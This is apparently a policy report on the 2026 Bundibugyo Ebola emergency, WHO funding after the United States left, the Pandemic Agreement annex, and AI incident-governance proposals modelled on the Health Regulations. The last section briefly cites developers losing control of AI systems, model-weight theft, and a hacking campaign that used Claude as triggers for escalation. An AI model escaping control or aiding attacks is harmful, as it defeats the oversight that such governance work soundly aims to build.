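On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the first declaration since the 2024 amendments took effect. He acted two days after a laboratory identified the virus, without waiting for an Emergency Committee to meet. The outbreak still became the second largest Ebola epidemic on record. By 1 December Congo had confirmed 12,484 cases and 6,162 deaths, according to WAM's *Ebola death toll reaches 6,162 in DR Congo, cases exceed 12,000* (2026).

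The cause was Bundibugyo virus, one of several related viruses that cause Ebola disease. Scientists first identified it in Uganda in 2007, and its only previous outbreak in Congo, in 2012, ended after 59 cases. A different species, Zaire, caused Congo's 15 other earlier outbreaks. The licensed vaccine and the test that Congo's local laboratories used were both made for Zaire.

### Weeks of undetected spread

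Health officials in north-eastern Congo began to worry about possible Ebola deaths in mid-April, according to Michigan Public (2026). The first suspected case that investigators have identified was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April and died in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province. The health minister later said that moving the body to Mongbwalu, a nearby mining town, may have started the outbreak there (Magome, 2026). If officials were already worried a week before the health worker fell ill, he or she was probably not the first person to catch the virus. Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist, said on 20 May that the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier.

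The laboratory in Bunia tested its first samples on 30 April and found no Ebola. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May. The next day the national research institute in Kinshasa found an Ebola virus in 8 of 13 samples, and on 15 May it confirmed the species as Bundibugyo. Congo's government declared an outbreak that day.

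Uganda confirmed its first case on the same day, in a Congolese man who had died in a Kampala hospital. A second traveller from Congo tested positive in Kampala on 16 May. The two had no apparent link to each other, which suggested a much larger outbreak across the border.

Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, count 20 days between the first known symptoms and the first positive result. The WHO called this a four-week gap, although its own dates give about three weeks. Both counts leave out any spread before 24 April. Akem and Oben cite Imperial College London modelling that estimated about 400 to 800 actual cases in Congo by 17 May, when laboratories had confirmed eight.

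### A test for a different species

The Bunia laboratory used GeneXpert, an automated machine that tests for a virus's genetic material with a ready-made cartridge. Its Ebola cartridge detects only the Zaire species. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) describes the cartridge as the local test that responders used most widely in past outbreaks. Twenty samples from Rwampara, a district near Bunia, came back negative.

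The cartridge worked as designed, but the result was misleading. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a negative result from a trusted test may have steered doctors towards malaria and other illnesses with similar early symptoms. Samples then had to travel about 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa. The institute's director, Jean-Jacques Muyembe, said that Goma was the only city besides Kinshasa with a laboratory able to identify other species, and rebels controlled Goma (Dawn, *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected in Congo*, 2026).

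The Kinshasa institute already had tests that could detect Bundibugyo, and it sequenced the virus within 16 hours. But manufacturers had little reason to make a portable test for a species that had caused two small outbreaks in 19 years. Akande and colleagues found that none of the 94 products under development for Ebola and related viruses specifically targeted Bundibugyo. By the autumn, the number of laboratories in Congo able to detect the species had risen from one to 19, and together they processed more than 3,000 tests a day.

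The missing test does not fully excuse the delay in raising the alarm. A state does not have to identify a virus before notifying the WHO, and the United Kingdom had not waited for a diagnosis in the case of the *Hondius*. In Ituri, the deaths of four health workers prompted an alert while the cause was still unknown, but the earlier deaths, which had worried officials in April, apparently did not.

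### A declaration before the committee

Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, as Article 12 requires, and declared the emergency early on a Sunday, 12 days after the alert from Mongbwalu. The Ebola declarations of 2014 and 2019 had taken 138 and 350 days. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons under each condition in Article 1.

| Condition | Tedros's reasons |
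|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri; deaths among health workers; 8 of 13 samples positive; great uncertainty about the true size; conflict; no approved vaccine or treatment |
| Risk to other states through international spread | Two confirmed cases in Kampala; high risk to Congo's neighbours because of travel and trade |
| Need for a coordinated international response | Countries had to work together to find the extent of the outbreak, coordinate surveillance and expand the response |

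Each reason addresses the condition it is listed under, which was not true of the committees' reasons for waiting in 2018 and 2019. Tedros treated uncertainty as evidence of danger, as he had with mpox in 2022. He also treated the need for international help as a reason to declare an emergency, which the June 2019 committee had not.

Tedros said in a briefing on 20 May (WHO, 2026) that he had acted before the committee met because of "the need for urgent action". The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, so acting first saved about two days. It may have saved more, since the committees of 2019 and January 2020 needed several meetings to reach the same advice. But a committee may be reluctant to contradict a Director-General who has already announced his decision, so the committee's agreement in May is weaker evidence that he was right than the same advice would have been beforehand.

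Because Tedros declared the emergency on 17 May before hearing the committee, he published only "WHO advice" with the declaration. He issued formal temporary recommendations on 22 May, after the committee had met. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) lists them in full. Among other things, he asked Congo and Uganda to negotiate safe corridors for responders, test for the right species, trace contacts for 21 days and screen departing travellers. He also asked all States Parties to report every quarter on what they had done.

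### Why it was not a pandemic emergency

At the same time, Tedros had to decide whether the event was a pandemic emergency, the higher level that the amendments created. He ruled that it was not, and the committee agreed. Neither the declaration nor the statement on the committee's meeting explains why.

The most likely reason the WHO did not declare a pandemic emergency is that it rated the risk as high in Congo and the region but low for the world. A pandemic emergency requires wide spread to and within several states, or a high risk of it, and when the committee met, Uganda had only two confirmed cases, both imported, and no known onward transmission. A critic could reply that a high regional risk is a high risk to several states. Akem and Oben report that by 29 May Uganda had nine confirmed cases, at least three of them in health workers. The decision has held up so far, because by early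 December Congo was the only country where the virus was still spreading. Declaring a pandemic emergency would also have had almost no additional legal effect.

### Travel restrictions against advice

On 17 May, WHO advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures "have no basis in science". It was more careful in its temporary recommendations five days later. It did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time", and it asked states to report any measure that affected international traffic.

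By 20 May the United States had already barred citizens of Congo, Uganda and Sudan from entering, according to Health Policy Watch. (The outlet may have meant South Sudan, which borders Ituri.) A ban based on citizenship is a poor match for the risk of infection, because it excludes a Congolese citizen who has lived abroad for years but admits an American who has just left Bunia. One of the first confirmed foreign patients was an American who had been working in Congo and was evacuated to Germany.

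The WHO's alternative, screening travellers as they left, could miss cases because someone infected with Bundibugyo can feel well for up to 21 days and pass a temperature check. France later diagnosed a case in a person returning from a humanitarian mission, and the virus also reached Kenya and Nigeria. But a ban on foreigners would not have stopped a French aid worker from coming home. The November recommendations still advised against unnecessary interference with flights and asked other countries to identify and assess travellers who might have been exposed.

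### From eight confirmed cases to more than 12,000

By 27 May, laboratories had confirmed the virus in 13 of Congo's health zones, the districts that run local health services, up from three on 15 May. The table combines counts from Akem and Oben, *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, Akande and colleagues, WAM, and two WHO updates (*Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026, and WHO, 2026).

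| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths | Health zones affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | 125 | 17 | 13 |
| 24 June | 1,000 | 254 | 33 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 60 |
| 5 October | 8,665 | 4,178 | 64 |
| 17 November | More than 11,000 | More than 5,400 | 67 |
| 1 December | 12,484 | 6,162 | 69 |

The early death rates look low partly because many patients had not yet recovered or died, and because laboratories had not confirmed most of the suspected deaths.

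When the committee met again on 18 August, Congo had more than 5,000 confirmed cases. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the members described the epidemic's rapid growth and spread within Congo as "of grave concern". Tedros kept the emergency in force. In his new recommendations, he advised Congo to work from a single national plan and added a section on gatherings and movement inside the country.

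The committee met for a third time on 17 November, and Tedros again kept the emergency in force. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that the committee asked for faster trials of vaccines and treatments, and for shorter delays between a patient's first symptoms, diagnosis and care. The committee also wanted health facilities to stop unsafe injections, which were infecting people.

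Confirmed cases rose by about 31 a day between late May and late June, and by about 76 a day from then until late August. Since early October they have risen by about 67 a day. The epidemic has therefore not grown exponentially since the summer, though a shortage of testing could also hold the count steady. On 3 December Africa CDC said that 24 of the 69 affected zones had gone more than 21 days without a new case. It also said that the epidemic had caused 1.5 times as many cases and deaths as the West African epidemic had at the same stage, according to Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026).

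### Before and after the alarm

If Tedros had declared an emergency on 5 May, the day the WHO first heard of the illness, the declaration would have come 12 days earlier. The virus had been spreading for weeks by then, and most of the cases came months later. The epidemic therefore grew large mainly because of what happened before the alarm and the response that followed it.

The evidence that late detection of the outbreak made the epidemic larger is strongest for the early period. A suitable test in Bunia on 30 April might have identified the virus two weeks sooner, when there were fewer chains of infection to trace. Late detection explains less about the autumn, when doctors knew what they were looking for and could test thousands of samples a day, but responders were still finding many patients too late. Of the 40 deaths newly reported on 1 December, 25 occurred outside treatment centres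 (Herriman, 2026, *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1*).

Responders also had no approved vaccine or treatment. In 2018 they could vaccinate patients' contacts in these same provinces, and that epidemic ended after about 3,470 cases. In May 2026 the WHO's research lead, Vasee Moorthy, expected the most promising Bundibugyo vaccine to take six to nine months to reach trials. A second candidate might be ready in two or three months, but it had no animal data. Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) reports that vaccination of contacts with an experimental vaccine began on 30 November. A vaccine would probably have helped, but earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks ended without one, and the WHO warned in August that vaccines could not replace tracing, isolation and safe burial.

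Armed conflict made all of these harder. Fighting in Ituri displaced more than 100,000 people in the months around the outbreak's start. In the first weeks, insecurity kept teams from following contacts, and several contacts fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them. By November the WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care in Congo since the declaration, according to Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026). On 29 November attackers set fire to a health centre in Beni after staff from a treatment centre had visited it. Conflict alone cannot explain the epidemic's size, because armed groups also attacked health workers during the smaller epidemic of 2018 to 2020.

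The WHO's first money arrived quickly. By 20 May Tedros had approved $3.9 million from the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, and a team of 35 experts from the WHO and Congo's health ministry had reached Bunia with nearly seven tonnes of supplies. The money was enough to start a response but far too little to sustain one, since in 2019 the WHO had needed $98 million for six months' work in the same region. In August Tedros was still asking governments for resources, and the United Nations made its own appeal. By late November Médecins Sans Frontières was saying that the response in North Kivu was too slow and that the virus was spreading in health facilities that lacked supplies. Its complaint is good evidence of shortages, but it does not show how much they were due to late funding and how much to roads and fighting.

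Cuts to international health programmes are the most disputed cause. Akande and colleagues report that development aid for health fell by 21% in a single year, driven by a 67% fall in contributions from the United States. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the 2025 closure of USAID, the American aid agency, weakened the detection of outbreaks worldwide. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said instead that the WHO had been "a little late" to identify the outbreak. Tedros answered that the WHO supports countries' own surveillance and does not replace it. He declined to blame the cuts, saying it would be "very difficult to associate it with funding alone".

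His caution was reasonable. The Zaire-only test predates the cuts, and a better-funded laboratory with the same cartridge would have got the same negative result. But more surveillance staff might have noticed the cluster of deaths sooner, or sent samples to Kinshasa after the first negative test. Nobody has yet shown that a particular cut removed a person or programme that would have caught the outbreak. The WHO's budget had also shrunk after the United States left.

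### Uganda

Uganda had the same virus and no vaccine either, and its outbreak ended with 20 cases and two deaths. The WHO declared it over on 25 August.

Uganda's laboratory identified Bundibugyo four days after the first patient entered hospital. The government quarantined contacts, sent response teams to border crossings and postponed Martyrs' Day, a religious festival that can draw two million people. In late May Uganda was following 436 contacts of nine confirmed patients, about 48 for each, whereas Congo had listed 2,635 contacts for 125 confirmed patients, about 21 for each. Congo had another 906 suspected cases.

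Uganda's outbreak was easier to contain, because it began with travellers who went to hospitals in a peaceful capital, while Congo's had spread for weeks through a mining region at war before anyone identified it. Still, the same declaration covered both countries, so it cannot explain why Uganda's outbreak ended at 20 cases and Congo's passed 12,000.

Kenya and Nigeria also contained the cases that reached them, and in early December Africa CDC expected both to declare their outbreaks over before the end of the month. Unlike doctors in Bunia in April, they already knew which virus to test for, because the alarm had been raised.

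## Money and membership: the United States leaves the WHO

The WHO faced the outbreaks of 2026 with about a fifth less money than it had planned, largely because the United States, its biggest funder, had stopped paying. The American government gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the organisation, and announced a year later that it had left. The WHO still counts the United States as a member because the United States has not paid what it owes. The older version of the Regulations also still binds the country.

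### How the WHO is paid

Member states pay dues, which the WHO calls assessed contributions. Each state's share depends mainly on the size of its economy, and the WHO can spend the money on anything the Assembly has approved. The WHO puts dues at less than 20% of its total budget. The rest comes from voluntary gifts, largely from governments. Donors earmark most of these gifts, according to Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*.

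Under this arrangement, a few donors can decide much of what the WHO does. In February 2026 Tedros told its Executive Board that he wanted "a WHO that's no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", Dawn reported. Governments had already accepted part of this argument in 2022. Dues had covered only 16% of the approved budget in 2020–2021, and governments agreed to raise them in steps until they covered half of the core budget by 2030–2031. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a 20% increase in dues, worth about $180 million over two years.

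*WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that the WHO collects about 70% of member states' dues and was still owed more than $184 million for 2025 alone. A state that falls far enough behind can lose its vote in the Assembly, and nine states had no vote for this reason in May 2026.

Money for emergencies comes from several places.

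| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Base budget for all the WHO's work | $4.2 billion | 2026–2027 |
| Health Emergencies Programme, within the base budget | $918.5 million | 2026–2027 |
| Separate appeals for emergencies and polio | About $2 billion | 2026–2027 |
| Contingency Fund for Emergencies | $19.5 million, against a target of $100 million | Start of 2026 |

These figures come from Sassmannshausen and from Cullinan's *Grim Warning of Dwindling Funds for Emergencies* (2026). The WHO may never receive the full $2 billion it has appealed for. Annette Heinzelmann, its emergency director for the Eastern Mediterranean, told the Assembly that the emergencies programme had been $553 million short in 2024 and 2025, and that her region's emergency workforce had been cut by half.

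### Two notices of withdrawal

President Donald Trump first gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO on 6 July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. That month, the House of Representatives passed a spending bill that would have required the State Department to pay at least $119 million in dues and barred it from using the bill's funds to withdraw (Salaam-Blyther, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020, *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*). President Joe Biden retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, before the required one-year notice period had ended.

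Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The White House cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and other crises, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states' political influence, and the size of American payments. It also claimed that China contributed nearly 90% less than the United States despite its much larger population.

The complaint about political influence has some basis in the WHO's hesitation over Ebola in 2014 and its public praise of China in January 2020. But a government that leaves gives up its vote on reforms that might make the WHO more independent. The comparison with China's payments is weaker, because dues follow the size of a country's economy, not its population. China's share for 2024–2025 was about 15%, against 22% for the United States. The gap approaches 90% only if it includes voluntary contributions,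 which the United States had chosen to make.

UN Watch, an advocacy group critical of the United Nations, reports in *UN’s World Health Organization Held U.S. Flag Hostage* that during the year of notice the United States stopped its funding, withdrew its staff from the WHO and began to replace joint work with direct agreements with other countries. Lawrence Gostin, the global health lawyer who had studied the emergency committees, told Fortune (2026) that the United States was unlikely to reach agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries. He doubted that China would sign one, although many new viruses first appear there.

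### Budget and staff cuts

The United States had provided about 20% of the WHO's operating budget, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. Chatham House's *Global health reform cannot wait for a new world order* (2026) puts the resulting shortfall at $600 million. The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Other large donors were also reducing their aid, so the American withdrawal does not explain the whole cut.

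By 13 March 2026, 2,507 staff had left the WHO, 1,232 of them because it had abolished their posts. Sassmannshausen reported that the reductions would reach nearly a quarter of the workforce by mid-year.

Tedros told the Assembly in May 2026 that the restructuring was complete and the WHO had "reached a position of stability", allAfrica reported. But the Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* found that the WHO spent $3.4 billion in 2025, received only $3.1 billion and drew on its reserves, and it predicted further cuts.

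### Whether the United States has left

The WHO's Constitution has no clause that allows a member to leave. The United States is a special case because, when it joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". The United Nations' formal notice to other governments, *United States of America* (2025), gives 22 January 2026 as the date the withdrawal would take effect.

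By that date the United States had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025. The State Department told the American broadcaster NPR that the country would not pay before leaving. Estimates of the debt range from about $260 million to $280 million. The American government says the 1948 arrangement does not require it to pay. Gostin called leaving without paying "unlawful", but saw nothing to stop the president, since nobody had sued and Congress was not acting. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, thought a sovereign country was entitled to leave.

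According to Just Security, a legal report from the Director-General to the Executive Board left open which year counts as the "current fiscal year" and whether payment is a condition of leaving or a separate debt. The words "provided, however" in the 1948 text read most naturally as a condition, which favours the WHO. But if the current year means only the year of the notice, the United States might have to pay for 2025 but not for 2024 before it could leave.

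The WHO has no court that could settle whether the United States can leave before paying its debt. Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, reported the Director-General's view that members need not accept the withdrawal until the United States pays. In May 2026 an Assembly committee agreed without debate to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt remains. In Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026), Gian Luca Burci, formerly the WHO's chief lawyer, called the decision "consequential" because it treats the United States as a member in arrears.

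The WHO has handled an exit this way before. When seven Soviet-bloc countries announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving, the WHO refused to accept it and listed them as inactive members. They began to return after Stalin's death. According to Think Global Health, all the communist countries except China and North Korea were back by 1956 and paid only 5% of their missed dues. This precedent makes it easy for a later American government to come back, but it also suggests that the United States will pay little of its debt.

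Argentina also announced that it was leaving, because it objected to the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and would not let an international body interfere with its sovereignty. Unlike the United States, Argentina had not reserved a right to withdraw, so its legal case for leaving is weaker. Paraguay asked the Assembly to recognise the withdrawal, while Germany and others preferred to leave the matter open. The Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and decided that no further action was desirable for the time being.

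### Membership is separate from the Regulations

A state can be a party to the Regulations without being a member of the WHO, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are. Article 64 lets a non-member that has joined the Regulations withdraw from them with six months' notice. The American withdrawal notice of 2025 concerned only the WHO's Constitution. In July 2025, the United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the Regulations, and its officials warned that the amendments would otherwise have bound the country regardless of its withdrawal from the WHO.

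Seven of the eleven states that rejected the amendments were waiting for their parliaments to act, but the United States objected to the amendments themselves. Rubio and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that they were vague, threatened national sovereignty and could let the WHO order lockdowns.

The amended Regulations, circulated in the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), do not support the claim about lockdowns. They still define recommendations as "non-binding advice", and Article 3 still affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. A better argument is about consent, because an amendment binds a government that does nothing for ten months, which may be too short for a parliament to examine it. This objection applies even to harmless amendments and is close to the reason the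 seven states gave.

There are now three groups of states.

| States | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| Most States Parties | The 2024 amendments, since 19 September 2025 |
| The four that had rejected the 2022 amendments | A longer timetable: they could reject the 2024 amendments until 19 March 2026, and the text otherwise took effect on 19 September 2026 |
| Those that rejected the 2024 amendments, including the United States | The earlier text, unless they withdraw the rejection |

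A few states have joined late. The amendments came into force for Canada on 19 May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement.

Under general treaty law, the earlier text governs dealings between a state that accepted the amendments and one that rejected them. The United States must therefore still notify the WHO, answer its questions and justify severe travel restrictions, but it does not have to create a National IHR Authority or help with access to health products. The practical differences are small because the amendments added few firm duties.

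### The Coordinating Financial Mechanism

Poorer states wanted the 2024 amendments to include money for core capacities. The amendments created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, in a new Article 44 bis, which must analyse what countries need, identify available funding, help states apply for it and try to raise more. The mechanism answers to the World Health Assembly.

The mechanism is not a fund with guaranteed income, so its value depends on what donors offer. The separate Pandemic Fund does make grants, which totaled $1.4 billion across 128 countries by May 2026. The new mechanism could help a health ministry find and apply for such grants, but it cannot replace the money lost when a donor leaves. It began work just as several donors were cutting their aid.

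### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States, which had withdrawn from the negotiations. It covers preventing pandemics and sharing vaccines, tests and treatments more fairly. Unlike the Regulations, it binds only states that expressly join it, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Governments cannot sign it until they agree on an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

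The annex is meant to settle the terms of a long-standing bargain, in which countries where a virus appears would quickly share samples and genetic sequences and in return would be guaranteed some of the products that companies develop from them. Under Article 12 of the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their production in a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The annex still has to define "participating manufacturer".

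Governments missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026, and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the systems that the African Group and the European Union each proposed in July. Both would use a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, existing sequence databases and binding contracts. They differ over where samples and data should be kept, who may use them and when a company begins to owe something in return.

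Under the African proposal, states or regional centres would keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would need one agreement with a country or regional centre for access and another with the WHO for sharing benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. This would give poorer countries a way to make manufacturers share benefits in return for access. It might also slow research by delaying access. In January 2020, laboratories around the world could start work on COVID-19 tests as soon as the genome was public. Supporters can reply that sharing without conditions brought African countries few vaccines when they needed them.

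States also disagree about the contracts. More than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025, and some want them in the annex. Others want the annex to set only minimum terms and leave the WHO to negotiate with each company. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to bargain down its obligations, but negotiators would have to settle more details before anyone could sign.

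A separate WHO framework for influenza offers a precedent. According to the WHO, it has produced 19 contracts in which manufacturers promise more than 900 million vaccine doses and other supplies in a future influenza pandemic. This shows that companies are willing to sign such contracts, but no pandemic has yet tested whether they will deliver.

The ninth round of talks on the annex ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Negotiators reported "significant progress" on access and benefits and planned three more rounds from January to March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). They aim to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

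### Can the WHO manage without its largest funder?

These events may show that the WHO, though responsible for the whole world, still depends on its richest member. After the United States stopped paying, the WHO lost about a fifth of its planned base budget and nearly a quarter of its staff, and its contingency fund held less than $20 million when the Ebola epidemic began. No other government replaced the American money in full.

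Other evidence suggests that the system has kept working. After the United States announced that it had left, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands reported the *Hondius* outbreak, the WHO alerted other governments, and Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola within two days of the laboratory result. The WHO's finances also improved somewhat. In May 2025 it had secured 60% of its base budget for 2026–2027, and a year later the gap was about 10% of a budget it had already cut. Some observers thought the American exit had pushed other governments to finish the Pandemic Agreement, according to OPB's *For the first time, the U.S. is absent from WHO's annual assembly* (2025). If so, the effect did not last long enough for them to finish the annex.

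Both readings are partly right, because raising an alarm costs much less than responding to an outbreak. The Director-General's legal powers do not depend on American money, but field staff, laboratories and supplies depend heavily on donors. Detecting an outbreak also takes trained people, and the harm from losing them may show only later. The WHO's independent oversight committee warned in 2026 that the organisation had cut its emergency teams after the 2008 financial crisis, and that this hurt its response when Ebola reached West Africa several years later. A few months of normal notifications and one fast declaration are too little evidence to rule out a repeat.

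The system has also not faced a dangerous outbreak that began in the United States after its withdrawal. The American government would still have to notify the WHO, an organisation it says it has left. If the government refused, the WHO could do little more than tell other governments what it knew.

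## What AI governance proposals borrow from the Regulations

Several recent proposals for handling AI catastrophic risk cite the Regulations as a precedent, but they borrow different parts. Some would create an international power to stop dangerous AI work. Others would add a list of events that always trigger an alarm, a deadline for reporting, or an official who can declare an emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the problem "fundamentally institutional", because nobody has the job of deciding when an AI incident has become an international emergency. The WHO's Director-General has that job for outbreaks, which explains much of the interest in the Regulations. Some proposals also credit the WHO with powers it does not have.

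### A power to halt dangerous work

The strongest powers appear in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the group that produced it, which included staff from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

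The report proposes that governments should be able to act together at short notice against a catastrophic AI risk by suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing financial flows. An appendix pairs each proposal with an example from another field. The example for these measures is the Emergency Committee, with the note "rapid emergency response".

The Emergency Committee cannot halt anything. It advises the Director-General, whose recommendations do not bind states, so the proposal needs a power that nobody at the WHO has. In 2020 the Chinese government closed off Wuhan, and other governments closed their borders. The committee is also a poor model for acting quickly. It advised three times against declaring an emergency in eastern Congo, and the declaration of May 2026 was quick because Tedros did not wait for a committee.

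The United Nations Security Council is a closer precedent, because it can order every member state to freeze assets. But any of its five permanent members can veto such an order, and they include the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies.

The appendix presents its examples only as "relevant international experience", so it may cite the committee simply as a way for experts to meet quickly in a crisis. The report also says that AI governance cannot copy existing institutions and suggests that conventions could gradually create obligations for states. On that reading, the power to halt AI work would come from a new treaty. The history of the Regulations gives little reason to expect one soon, since governments kept the WHO's recommendations non-binding when they amended them in 2024.

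The report also takes the WHO's epidemic reporting as a model for AI. Companies and research institutions would have to assess their systems' risks in a standard way and share the results. The Regulations impose duties on states, not on private organisations, so the private laboratory that received a sample from a Wuhan pneumonia patient in December 2019 had no duty under them to tell the WHO what it found. With AI, a private company will often be the only one that knows of a danger, so a reporting duty that covered only governments would miss many dangers.

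### A list of events that always count

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the Regulations more narrowly and accurately. It proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

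The assessor begins by asking whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident is outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often are. Criterion 3 then sends three kinds of event straight to "escalate", even if nobody has yet suffered harm:

- an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone takes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever has them to run it;
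- a developer loses control of a system.

The researchers modelled this criterion on the diseases that a state must always report under Annex 2. Their other criteria overlap only partly with the decision instrument.

| Decision instrument in the Regulations | Closest match among the eight criteria |
|---|---|
| Four diseases that always require notification | Criterion 3: three kinds of event that always escalate |
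| Is the public health impact serious? | Criterion 5: type of harm, and its severity on a five-level scale |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | None |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Criterion 6: whether containing the incident takes several countries |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | None |
| None | Criterion 4: whether to judge related incidents as a group |
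| None | Criterion 7: permanent harm in one country that affects others |
| None | Criterion 8: a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere |

The reasoning behind criterion 3 is sound. A state must report a single case of smallpox because other countries would lose time if it waited to see how many people fell ill. Gomez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. For example, a developer might discover that someone had stolen a model's weights but be unable to see what the thief did with them.

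Existing laws would often not cover such a theft. Under SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, the theft counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The European Union's AI Act also defines serious incidents mostly by harm that has already happened.

Annex 2 requires a state to report even one human infection with a new influenza subtype. Gomez and colleagues describe this item on the WHO's list as "novel influenza with human transmission", which could suggest that the virus must be spreading between people.

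Criterion 3 will be harder to apply than the list it is modelled on, because laboratories can test for smallpox but developers have no agreed test for loss of control. The researchers recognise the problem and argue that a trigger works only if the event is clearly defined and someone has the data to detect it. In Bunia in 2026, the trigger was clear, but the local test could not detect the species of Ebola involved.

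A list also leaves out whatever its drafters did not foresee, as the 1969 rules left out SARS. The Regulations now address this with a criterion for unusual or unexpected events. Gomez and colleagues considered making novelty a separate criterion but rejected it because they thought it was insufficient on its own and that other criteria covered the cases that mattered.

Their opening question about AI's role creates a similar gap. When they applied the criteria to an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, the result was "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. But under the Regulations, a state must report a serious and unusual illness even if it does not know the cause, as the United Kingdom did with the MV *Hondius*.

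The ricin plot was one of ten cases that the researchers used to test the criteria. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for a sudden, severe event, a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, but less well for harm that builds up over many small events. An incident that does not meet criterion 3 should normally be escalated only if it reaches severity level 4. The researchers report that neither the mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok nor psychological harm to chatbot users reached level 4 in any single category of harm, but they escalated both after judging the events as a group. This suggests that the result depended more on their judgement than on the written scale, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently.

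Some harms also have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has disclosed that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm triggered by harm on that scale would never stop. The WHO has a similar problem with polio, which Chan declared an emergency in 2014 and Tedros was still treating as one nine years later. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from banks, which track fraud losses and act when they exceed a set tolerance. They could have found a similar idea in Annex 1 of the Regulations, which requires local health workers to detect illness or death above the levels expected for the time and place.

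The "alert" result improves on the WHO's system, because governments did not add a lower level of warning to the Regulations in 2024. But the criteria do not specify who applies them. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary on the forum LessWrong, discusses laws that let developers decide whether to escalate. The longer paper points out that developers see most of the early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them. The Regulations have the same weakness, but they also let the WHO look for outbreaks itself. An AI version would need a body that could do the same.

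### A deadline for raising the alarm

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include little about how companies and governments would work together if prevention failed. It credits the Regulations with "mandatory, time-bounded signal escalation", which creates common knowledge of a danger while the facts are still uncertain.

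The duty to notify the WHO is mandatory, but its effect is weaker than that suggests. The 24 hours start only after a state has assessed the event, and the WHO at first shares the report only in confidence, so the event is far from common knowledge.

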